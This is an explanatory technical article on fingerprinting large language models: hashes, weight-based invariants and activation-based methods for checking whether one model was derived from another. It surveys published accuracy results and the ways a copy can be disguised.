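# Model fingerprints: tracking a neural network through training and checking where a model came from

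## What a model fingerprint is and what it is used for

A model fingerprint is a compact measurement of a neural network, used to compare the network with another one or with an earlier copy of itself. It comes from the network's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, or from its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A fingerprint can be much smaller than the network. A language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces models of that size to eight numbers each.

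People use such measurements to check whether a model has changed since an earlier point in its training, whether it behaves differently, and whether it descends from another model. Each question needs its own comparison, and the standard of evidence differs a lot between them, so one similarity score is not enough to answer all three.

The exact test of whether a model has changed is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula such as SHA-256 computes from the bytes of a file. Changing a single bit produces a completely different string, so two files with equal hashes can, for practical purposes, be treated as identical. Pythia is a family of open language models with published copies from all through training, and many researchers use it to study how models develop. A hash check in *Lagged Coupling* (2026), one such study, found copies of the Pythia-2.8B model that had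 different labels but identical weights. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports a similar fault, in which the copies published for training steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load the same weights. Anyone who tried to measure how the model changed between those steps would have compared identical weights.

Unequal hashes carry much less information than equal ones, because the new hash looks unrelated to the old one whether a single bit has flipped or the model has trained for another six months. To find out how much a model has changed, we need a graded measure and some idea of how much it normally changes over the same period.

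Comparing the behaviour of two models requires running both on the same questions. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small Pythia models with the same design and data source, varying only the random starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Accuracy on standard tests was largely the same from run to run, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So models with different starting weights can have nearly the same test scores and still disagree on many of the questions.

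Shared behaviour is also weak evidence of shared descent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave "teacher" models a preference for some animal and trained "student" models on number sequences the teachers wrote. Students sometimes picked up the preference even when their starting weights or architecture differed from the teacher's, though usually far more weakly than when the two were copies of one model.

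To show that one model descends from another, a comparison has to find something that derived models inherit and unrelated models lack. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters. A similarity score has to be judged against the scores of independent models. A score of 0.9 is strong evidence if independent models score 0.2, but not if they also score 0.9. The verdict is therefore statistical, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, describe it as generally probabilistic, without a cryptographic guarantee. Many methods also fall short of a proper statistical test. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most rely on an empirical threshold, a trained classifier, or the most similar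 candidate, with no guarantee about the error rate.

Money and reputations can depend on whether one model descends from another. Model owners want to trace leaked weights and enforce licences, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "inferring model heritage" among the tools for following how AI systems spread. In 2024 a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from another group's MiniCPM without proper attribution. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team acknowledged this and withdrew the model. Other accusations have met with more resistance, including those against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025) and Upstage's Solar Open 100B (Asia Business Daily, *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*).

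### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token in a table of learned values, called the embedding, to get a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks (32 in Mistral-7B). The blocks all have the same layout, but each has its own weights, which are learned numbers. Most of the weights are in weight matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that the block multiplies by the incoming vector.

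A block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention uses four matrices to mix information from earlier tokens into the current one. The query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, the value matrix produces the content to mix in, and the output matrix maps the mixture back into the main vector.

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. In the gated version, common in recent models, it has three matrices and computes

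$$y = \big( (xW_{\text{up}}) \odot \mathcal{A}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $\mathcal{A}$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The up matrix widens the vector, the gate matrix sets how strongly each entry of the widened vector comes through, and the down matrix shrinks the result to its old width. The entries of the widened vector are the layer's hidden units. Their order is arbitrary. Swap two columns in both the up and gate matrices, swap the matching two rows of the down matrix, and the model computes exactly the same function from weights in a different order. The hash changes, and so does any comparison that goes through the matrices position by position.

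Normalization layers rescale the vector before it enters the attention and feed-forward layers, and multiply each entry by its own learned weight. There are only a few thousand of these normalization weights per layer, compared with tens of millions of weights in a large matrix, and they have statistical quirks that matter later. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

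Activations are all the vectors a network computes while processing an input. They depend on the input as well as the weights, so comparing activations across models requires running every model on the same fixed list of inputs, called the probe set.

### Training, and what happens to a model afterwards

At each step of training, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next tokens, and adjusts all the weights slightly. A Pythia run takes 143,000 steps with 1,024 text sequences in each. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Resuming training exactly also requires other data, such as the optimizer's record of recent adjustments. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting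 weights. Van der Wal and colleagues provide ten seeds for each of five model sizes, so their collection is a useful source of models that are alike in almost everything except origin.

Finished models are usually modified. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, say 8 instead of 32. Pruning removes weights, hidden units or whole layers that seem to contribute little; one pruned version of Mistral-7B keeps 26 of the original 32 blocks. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, so the merged model has more than one parent.

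Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". This can cause confusion about where the student came from, because it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, but its weights started out as those of a Qwen model. He and colleagues accordingly find it very close to another member of the Qwen family, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. A weight fingerprint can detect that the model's weights came from Qwen, but not directly that it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's text.

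### Hashes, intrinsic fingerprints and planted fingerprints

Any of these modifications would change a model's file hashes. Quantization, for example, changes every one of them, even though the result is the same model in a smaller format. An intrinsic fingerprint is a quantity computed from the model itself that is meant to stay nearly constant when the weights change. Because the model needs no advance preparation, an auditor can use the fingerprint on models released years ago.

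A planted fingerprint has to be added before release. The owner trains the model to give an unusual response to a secret input, or writes a pattern into the weights, and later looks for that response or pattern in a suspect model. This can be more specific evidence than a resemblance, since the owner chose the mark. But adding the mark can make the model perform somewhat worse, and later training may erase it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making such marks more resistant to modification is an open problem.

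Papers use the term "fingerprint" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both the intrinsic and the planted kind, and call the planted kind invasive. Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use "fingerprint" only for the intrinsic kind and call a planted mark a watermark. A reader who sees a claim that a fingerprint "survives fine-tuning" should check which kind it refers to.

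Which tests someone can run depends on their access to the model. Anyone who has the weights (white-box access), as with open-weight models, can hash them, compute an intrinsic fingerprint from them, or run the model and record its activations. Someone who can only query the model (black-box access), such as a customer of a commercial service, can't hash the weights or measure them directly. With this access, an owner can still send the secret inputs of a planted fingerprint. An outsider can compare the model's answers with those of a suspected parent, which some researchers also count as fingerprinting. Grey-box access falls between the two, with the provider exposing some limited internal information.

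Methods that read a model's weights are much more reliable than methods that can only query it. Shao and colleagues tested eight methods on 149 model instances built from seven base models. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair of models gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two methods that read the weights reached 0.994 and 0.995, one based on activations reached 0.896, and the best of the four query-only methods reached 0.712. That last score is poor for evidence that might support an accusation, so a credible check on a closed model will usually require the company to hand over the weights or let somebody inspect them.

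### Cosine similarity

Many comparisons come down to one formula. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where length is the square root of the sum of squares:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}$$

For $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ it is exactly 1, because the vectors point in the same direction and their lengths don't affect the result. For $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$ it is 0. The minimum possible value is −1. The same calculation can compare two weight matrices of equal shape, even with millions of entries, if each is written out as one long list.

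Long lists of unrelated random numbers centred on zero have a cosine near 0, so for most weight matrices even a modest value stands out. But the cosine can also be high just because all the numbers are positive. The lists $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ score 0.96 above for this reason, even though their patterns are opposite, with the larger number second in one and first in the other. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* points out that normalization weights in many language models remain largely positive after training, which inflates the cosine whether or not the models are related.

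### Persistence and uniqueness

A fingerprint used to check whether one model was derived from another has to persist in derived models, or the check will miss copies. It also has to differ between independent models to avoid false matches. Researchers call these properties robustness and uniqueness.

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how persistence and uniqueness conflict in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Its fingerprint is a set of altered inputs. To make each one, the method takes an example that the model classifies with confidence, finds the smallest alteration that flips the model's answer, and multiplies that alteration by a factor $\tau$ greater than 1. The altered input then lies a little beyond the model's decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. If $\tau$ is too small, ordinary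 fine-tuning shifts the boundary past the input and a copy no longer gives the expected answer. If $\tau$ is too large, the alteration is so strong that independently trained models may give that answer as well. Persistence therefore sets a lower limit on $\tau$ and uniqueness an upper one. The method discards any example whose lower limit exceeds its upper limit.

Earlier methods of this type tend either to flag independent models as copies or to miss copies. *IrisFP* (2026) reports that one such method, ADV-TRA, catches most copies but often flags independent models, while another, UAP, flags fewer independent models but misses more copies.

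With language models, choosing what to measure involves the same trade-off. Independently trained models have very different weights, which helps make a fingerprint unique, but long further training or heavy pruning can change the weights substantially. Some weight fingerprints still work well after moderate changes. Among the 29 pairs that He and colleagues examine in detail, the lowest score is 0.97 for an ordinary derived model and 0.91 for one derived by pruning, quantization or distillation, while the highest score for an unrelated pair is 0.23. The gap is wide, but only 14 of the pairs are unrelated, which is too few to rule out rare false matches.

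Activations depend less on the exact arrangement of the weights, but models that learn from similar text process it similarly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models, none derived from another, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When the researchers replaced all the weights with fresh random ones, most pairs fell to between 0.31 and 0.54, so a good part of the resemblance comes from training. In a related test, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 against its own fine-tuned version and 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7b, which the researchers count as unrelated, so no threshold on that score classifies both pairs correctly.

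## Computing a fingerprint from the weights

The most direct weight fingerprint is the full vector of a model's weights, compared with another model's by cosine similarity. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that this is useful because the vector's direction barely changes once a language model has converged in pretraining, even through continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists a cosine of 0.9985 between Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found cosines from 0.01 to 0.27 between Llama-2-7B and six models of other origins.

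The calculation takes one pass over the weights, but the fingerprint is as big as the model, and every weight in one model needs a counterpart in the other. Sheared-Llama, a pruned descendant of Llama-2-7B with smaller matrices, scores 0. The score also depends on how it is calculated. For Llama-2-7B and its descendant Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, Zhang, Xu and Zheng report a cosine of 0.0098, while Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured 0.51 in *Ghost in the Transformer*. For Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, the corresponding values are 0.01 and 0.93. Presumably the researchers included different matrices or handled a changed vocabulary differently. Anyone who reports a flattened cosine should say which weights it includes.

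### Why raw weights mislead

A more serious problem is the arbitrary order of the hidden units. Take a layer with two of them, and write each unit's incoming weights as a row:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad A'=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With $A$, an input $(x_1,x_2)$ gives the first unit the value $x_1$ and the second the value $2x_2$. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first unit by 5 and the second by 7 and adds the results. If we swap the rows of $A$ to get $A'$, and also swap the 5 and the 7, the next layer adds the same two terms in the other order, so the output is identical for every input. But $A$ and $A'$ flatten to $(1,0,0,2)$ and $(0,2,1,0)$, which have no nonzero position in common, so the cosine has gone from 1 to 0.

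Swapping the rows of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. $A$ stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1. The swap only relabels the output axes, so the singular values of $A'$ are also 2 and 1.

Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 feed-forward layers, and shuffling them requires no training. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity between each model's weights and its parent's fell by between 0.93 and 0.99, nearly all of its value. In a gated feed-forward layer, doubling one column of the up matrix and halving the matching row of the down matrix also changes the weights without changing the output.

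An auditor can try to undo the shuffle by matching hidden units one to one, as the alignment program Re-Basin does. On GPT-2-style models with 30 million weights, this took Thakur and Khoury 388 milliseconds per pair, and the cost grows with the cube of the layer width. The alternative is to compute an invariant, a quantity that the shuffle cannot change. (The symmetry also has a statistical use, since an auditor can compute p-values from randomly reordered copies of a model.)

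### One number per matrix

The cheapest invariant is the overall size of each matrix. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use

$$t(W)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. The left-hand form needs no decomposition, only one pass over the weights. A block has seven large matrices, so a 32-layer model comes down to 224 numbers. For each of the seven types, the method plots $t$ against depth, stretches the shorter model's curve to the length of the longer one, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two curves. The score, which they call Trace, is the average of the seven correlations. The standard-deviation fingerprint that featured in the accusations against Huawei's Pangu is close kin to this, because the standard deviation of numbers centred on zero is their $t$ divided by the square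 root of how many there are.

Chen and colleagues report more than 110 model pairs, but only 57 are distinct. Each is counted twice because the researchers repeated the comparison after adding slight random noise to the weights. The 20 pairs that share a pretrained base all scored at least 0.997, while the 27 pairs of independent origin scored at most 0.62. The other 10 pairs, which were different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored at most 0.93. Trace also separates these same-series pairs from the independent ones, but less well, with an AUC of 0.85. The noise test gives reason for caution about scores in the middle of the range. Noise barely changed most scores, but it lowered the score for Mistral-7B against Mixtral-8x7B from 0.87 to 0.43.

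In the same paper's robustness tests, Trace stayed at 0.999 or above after quantization, merging and the removal of up to 30% of the weights. But Trace offers no protection against someone trying to hide a copy. If they multiply the value matrix in layer 5 by 3 and divide the output matrix by 3, the model computes the same function, but two of the seven curves have a kink. With a different factor for each layer, an adversary can produce almost any curve.

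### Products of attention matrices

Rescaling fails as a disguise if the fingerprint uses the two matrices together. To decide how much a token with vector $y$ matters to a token with vector $x$, an attention layer computes

$$(xW_Q)(yW_K)^\top = x\,W_QW_K^\top\,y^\top$$

The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, $W_QW_K^\top$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QC$ and $W_K$ with $W_KC^{-\top}$, for any invertible matrix $C$, can make both matrices look completely different, but the product doesn't change because the $C$'s cancel. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way, so a fingerprint can likewise use their product, $W_VW_O$.

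There is another disguise to deal with. An adversary can reorder the entries of the main vector throughout the model, adjusting the embedding, the normalization weights and every matrix to match. If $P$ is the reordering, the product becomes $PW_QW_K^\top P^\top$, with its rows and columns shuffled. The method in *HuRef* cancels $P$ by bringing in the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens, which the adversary has had to shuffle in the same way. For the query and key matrices the invariant has the form

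$$E\,W_QW_K^\top E^\top$$

where $E$ has one row per chosen token. With $n$ tokens this is an $n \times n$ table. Each layer contributes three tables, from the query-key, value-output and feed-forward matrices, and two models' tables are compared by cosine. Storage therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens; Zhang, Xu and Zheng put it at up to about a billion numbers. The method also turns the invariants into a picture, so that people can compare models by eye, and, as Xu and colleagues describe, checks the fingerprints with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a statement about the weights without revealing them.

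These invariants can still match a disguised model to its source, but long further training weakens the match. The score against Llama-2-7B is 0.999 for WizardMath-7B, 0.26 for CodeLlama-7B (500 billion further tokens) and 0.23 for Llemma-7B (700 billion). When Chen and colleagues ran the method on their 27 independent pairs, 26 scored within 0.1 of zero, but the pair Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored 0.38. If both sets of measurements are right, no threshold classifies all of these pairs correctly.

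Another weak point is the choice of tokens, which should never be left to an accuser. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used a genetic algorithm to search for tokens that would make Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike. After 100 generations, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95%, though neither model had changed.

Their own method, SELF, uses no tokens. It takes the singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$, which reordering rows and columns cannot change, and the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a square matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves alone.) The disguise turns $W_Q^\top W_K$ into $C^\top(W_Q^\top W_K)C^{-\top}$, which has the same eigenvalues. For each of the first eight layers, SELF keeps the 256 largest values of each kind and scales each list to a vector of length 1, which gives 4,096 numbers for a model of any size. The distance between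 two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, and SELF counts one model as derived from the other if the distance is below 24.

The invariance holds in practice. Zhang, Xu and Zheng reordered the main vector of OPT-1.3B and found a distance of 0.005 from the original. Scrambling the query and key matrices of the first eight layers gave 0.026. They then compared Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with 15 derived models and 20 unrelated ones. All the derived models came within 21, and none of the unrelated ones was closer than 34. Extensive further training and pruning can both bring a derived model close to the threshold. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was further trained extensively on code, is at 20.98, and one pruned Llama is at 23.25, only just inside the threshold.

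On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven base models, SELF classified 99.6% of comparisons correctly, against 98.3% for the *HuRef* invariants. Their AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.986 and 0.987 respectively. The 99.6% is somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose a threshold of 24 partly because accuracy on LeafBench peaks there, though any threshold from 22 to 26 gives over 99%. The choice of layers and matrices matters much more. With the last eight layers instead of the first eight, or with the value and output matrices instead of the query and key matrices, some unrelated models came out closer than some derived ones.

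### Spectra with layer alignment

SELF compares layer 1 with layer 1 and layer 8 with layer 8, which is awkward if somebody has deleted layer 3. Wang, Ma and colleagues designed GhostSpec for this situation. It computes the singular values of both $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ in every layer, keeps the largest ones, and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The distance between layer $i$ of model A and layer $j$ of model B is

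$$D_{ij}=\frac12\sum_{p\in\{qk,\,vo\}}\frac1r\,\big\lVert \hat s^{(i)}_{p,A}-\hat s^{(j)}_{p,B}\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat s$ is the rescaled list and $r$ its length. The alignment then pairs each layer of the shorter model with a different layer of the longer one. It has to keep the layers in order, and it pays a fixed penalty for every layer it skips between two matches. Dynamic programming finds the cheapest pairing without trying them all. A final formula turns the average distance along this pairing into a similarity between 0 and 1. For a 32-layer model of width 4,096 there are at most about 260,000 singular values to store. The expensive part is the decomposition of two large matrices per layer.

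With alignment, the pruned Sheared-Llama models score 0.89 and 0.90 against Llama-2-7B, although their flattened cosine was 0. On 55 model pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, GhostSpec reached an F1 of 0.987, against 0.901 for the flattened cosine. F1 is high only if a method catches most related pairs and flags few unrelated ones. Both F1 values use the threshold that gave each method its highest F1 on the test data.

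Other methods published in 2026 boil each spectrum down to a single number. He and colleagues, whose eight-number fingerprint has already come up, take the $r$ largest singular values of each gate matrix, divide them by their sum to get shares $\bar\sigma_i$, and compute

$$f=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{r}\bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i\Big)$$

This is an effective number of directions. For the toy layer above, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so $f$ is 1.89. If both singular values were equal, it would be 2. The method divides the layers into eight groups by depth and averages $f$ within each, so it can compare models of different depths without any alignment. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight averages.

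Eight points are few for a correlation, and errors appeared in a larger test, though there had been none on the smaller set of 29 pairs. The larger test used 120 pairs drawn from 25 models (30 related pairs and 90 unrelated) and gave an AUC of 0.987. A threshold of 0.9 caught 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged four of the unrelated ones (4.4%). Results can also depend heavily on details of the method. Using 16 depth groups instead of eight reduced the lowest score among the pruned, quantized and distilled models from 0.91 to 0.03.

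Zhang, Liu and colleagues summarize the spectrum by how heavy its tail is. With $\lambda_1\le\dots\le\lambda_n$ as the squared singular values and $k=n/2$, they compute

$$\alpha=1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)}$$

A small $\alpha$ means that a few directions dominate. The formula uses only ratios, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant has no effect. As with Trace, a 32-layer model has 224 numbers, and the score compares how $\alpha$ rises and falls with depth, this time by rank correlation. Computing the numbers for Llama-2-7B took 337 seconds on one GPU. When the researchers assigned 128 derived models to the closest of eight possible base models, they got 126 right (98.4%). The method therefore works well for sorting a collection, but it always assigns a model to one of the eight, so it can't identify a model that descends from none of them.

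### The price of invariance

A fingerprint gets its resistance to disguise by ignoring differences, and some of the ignored differences are real. Consider

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1.41&-0.71\\1.41&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 2 and 1, the same as those of $A$. But each of its hidden units mixes both inputs, and no reordering of units turns one layer into the other. Multiplying any matrix by a rotation on either side leaves its singular values unchanged. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values, so a huge number of different matrices share each set of singular values.

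Fine-tuned copies keep nearly the same spectrum as their parent because, by Weyl's inequality, a small change to a matrix causes only a small change in its singular values. But similar spectra don't guarantee that two models are related, because two labs that train similar architectures in similar ways may well get them too.

Some results suggest that this happens. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues retested GhostSpec on six models unrelated to Llama-2-7B, four scored between 0.80 and 0.94. Their own method scored the first-generation LLaMA-7B at 0.92 against Llama-2-7B, though they count the two as unrelated, and scored a merged model at only 0.80 against one of its parents. The same method scores Pangu Pro MoE at 0.91 against Qwen2.5-14B. This is no higher than the score for the two LLaMAs, so it is weaker evidence of a shared origin than it seems next to the 0.30 for Qwen1.5-14B.

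Chen and colleagues recover some of the lost information by comparing directions as well as sizes. Their second score, subspace alignment, takes the 256 strongest directions of each matrix in two models of the same shape and measures the angles between them, concentrating on the worst-aligned directions and layers. The score is very sensitive to fine-tuning and quantization. It was 0.976 after Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 10% of a set of 52,000 instructions and 0.889 after fine-tuning on the full set, while Trace stayed at 0.998 or above. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to four bits lowered it to 0.357. A low value is therefore no evidence against descent, but once the parent is known, the score is useful for measuring how much later processing has changed the weights. It also loses the protection against disguise, because shuffling hidden units scrambles the directions in some of the matrices.

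### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury keep far more of the weights than a spectrum does, and still get a quantity that shuffling hidden units cannot change. Their method starts from the product of the matrices that lead into and out of a feed-forward layer:

$$M=W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$$

Each entry of $M$ is a sum over hidden units, so reordering the units doesn't change it. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change it either. The product ignores the layer's nonlinear function, so it isn't what the layer computes, but it maps the main vector back to the same coordinates. For a model of width 4,096, $M$ has 16.8 million entries per block, and the method uses all of them.

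Comparing these products directly is complicated because independently trained models have part of $M$ in common. A transformer block adds its output to the vector that came in (a residual connection), so it only has to learn a correction. In trained networks of this kind, $M$ has an unusually strong diagonal, usually negative. The effect is so regular that Thakur and Khoury could use it to match each up matrix to its down matrix within a model. They matched every block correctly in GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA-2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, compared with at most 4% in untrained networks. When they trained a 24-layer network without residual connections, accuracy stayed at 3%. They suggest a plausible but unproven explanation, that the two matrices' updates are correlated because both belong to the same correction.

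A strong diagonal therefore shows that a model has been through training, and says nothing about whose model it is. As a test of lineage, its strength alone had an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. The remedy is to subtract it:

$$E=M-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the width and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The part removed is the average diagonal value, and $E$ is what is specific to the checkpoint. A small example shows the effect:

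$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between these is 0.80, almost entirely because both diagonals are negative. Both have an average diagonal value of −2. Subtracting it leaves

$$E_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad E_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and their cosine is 0.

To compare two models, the method computes $E$ for every block and takes the cosine between each block of one model and each block of the other. It gives less weight to blocks with a weak diagonal, finds the best one-to-one matching of blocks, and averages the cosines of the matched blocks. It classifies the models as related if this average exceeds the reference model's highest score with any independent model.

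Thakur and Khoury tested this on small networks that they trained themselves, so they knew which ones were related. They used 52 pairs of simple feed-forward networks, 30 of them related, and 45 pairs of GPT-2-style models with 30 million weights, 21 of them related. The AUC was 1.0 on both sets. In the GPT-2 set, the lowest score for a derived model was 0.855, after pruning 70% of the weights, and the highest for an unrelated one was 0.004. Students distilled from a teacher but trained from fresh weights correctly scored about 0.002. A further 159 pairs of simple networks also gave an AUC of 1.0, but the gap was narrower. A network that had lost 85% of its weights scored 0.58, and the closest unrelated one scored 0.20.

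When the weights aren't disguised, the new method has no advantage over the plain weight cosine, which also had an AUC of 1.0 on the first two sets. After shuffling, the weight cosine's AUC on the 52 pairs fell to 0.86, and the gap between related and unrelated pairs shrank from 76 standard deviations to 2. Shuffling didn't affect the centered signature, and its AUC stayed at 1.0 when the researchers also rescaled the units and then fine-tuned the result. Re-Basin was equally accurate but needed more computation, as mentioned above. The centered signature's accuracy comes mostly from the product, not the centering, since uncentered products also separated the GPT-2 pairs perfectly. Centering lowered the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015, which would matter mainly for detecting faint traces of ancestry.

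Public models provide such a case. Compared with Llama-2-7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996, and CodeLlama scored 0.336 after long further training. Seven independently trained models of the same shape, including OpenLLaMA, Baichuan and Yi, scored 0.0004 or less. CodeLlama's score is still about 800 times that of the closest unrelated model, whereas the *HuRef* invariants placed it below an unrelated model.

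The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 159 pairs come from only three reference networks, and the 45 GPT-2 pairs from three test models, so many of the comparisons repeat much the same information. The Llama-2 study has seven independent models to compare with, so the smallest p-value the paper's formula allows is 1/8.

The method also requires both models to have the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which model was derived from the other. Thakur and Khoury trained one small network to lower its score, and the score fell to the level of an independent model while the network's loss rose by only 1.5%.

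A simpler way to defeat the signature is to reorder the entries of the main vector. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the vector would destroy the signature, but argue that the learned normalization weights of current models rule this out. Those weights don't rule out reordering, because an adversary can reorder them to match. Zhang, Xu and Zheng did this to OPT-1.3B with no meaningful change in its output. Reordering would turn $M$ into $PMP^\top$, which has the same diagonal sum but its other entries in new places, so the cosine would collapse. An auditor would first have to put the entries back in order, perhaps by matching the columns of the two embedding tables.

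### Which fingerprint for which job

| Job | Fingerprint | Numbers stored (7B model) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check for an undisguised copy of the same shape | Flattened cosine | About 7 billion | Any reordering defeats it |
| Sorting a large collection into known families | Tail exponents (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | 224 | Always names a family, even if none is right |
| Suspect with layers removed or added | GhostSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 260,000 | High scores for some unrelated models |
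| Suspect with disguised attention weights or a reordered main vector | SELF (Zhang, Xu and Zheng) | 4,096 | Heavy pruning or retraining comes close to the threshold |
| Same-shape suspect with shuffled hidden units or long further training | Centered residual signature (Thakur and Khoury) | About 540 million | Reordering the main vector; few independent models tested |
| Measuring how far a known derivative has moved | Subspace alignment (Chen and colleagues) | Over 200 million | Low scores do not rule out descent |

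## Computing a fingerprint from internal activations

An activation fingerprint records the activations a network computes rather than its weights. Shuffling a copied model's hidden units doesn't hide the copy, because the vectors that pass from block to block stay the same. But the result depends on which inputs the models process.

### From probe set to score

The first step is to fix the probe set. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested between 10 and 1,000 inputs from each of five datasets. Most similarity scores settled after 200 to 300 inputs, but the scores depended on the dataset. The gap in similarity between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements for testing toxicity detectors. A similarity threshold chosen with one probe set may therefore not work with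 another.

Fine-tuning can change a model most on the subject it was tuned for, so it helps to compute the fingerprint from prompts on several topics. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used six, including mathematics, code, medicine and everyday questions. WizardMath-7B, which was fine-tuned on mathematics, had a fingerprint similarity to its parent of 0.965 with mathematics prompts and at least 0.986 with each of the other five topics.

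The list should also stay secret until the comparison. Tang and colleagues trained two models to evade the trajectory fingerprint described below, using 200 inputs that the attacker had chosen. On those inputs the similarity to the original fell towards −1, the minimum, but on the owner's private inputs it stayed above 0.5. However, a secret list lets an accuser pick inputs that suit the accusation, as with the token choice in the *HuRef* invariants. A neutral party could avoid both problems by drawing the inputs at random from a large dataset.

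Chat models normally receive a question inside a template that marks the user's turn and the reply, while base models receive plain text. The AttnDiff procedure gives every model the bare prompt, without the template. Each model still splits the prompt with its own tokenizer, so the same sentence may be 30 tokens long in one model and 34 in another.

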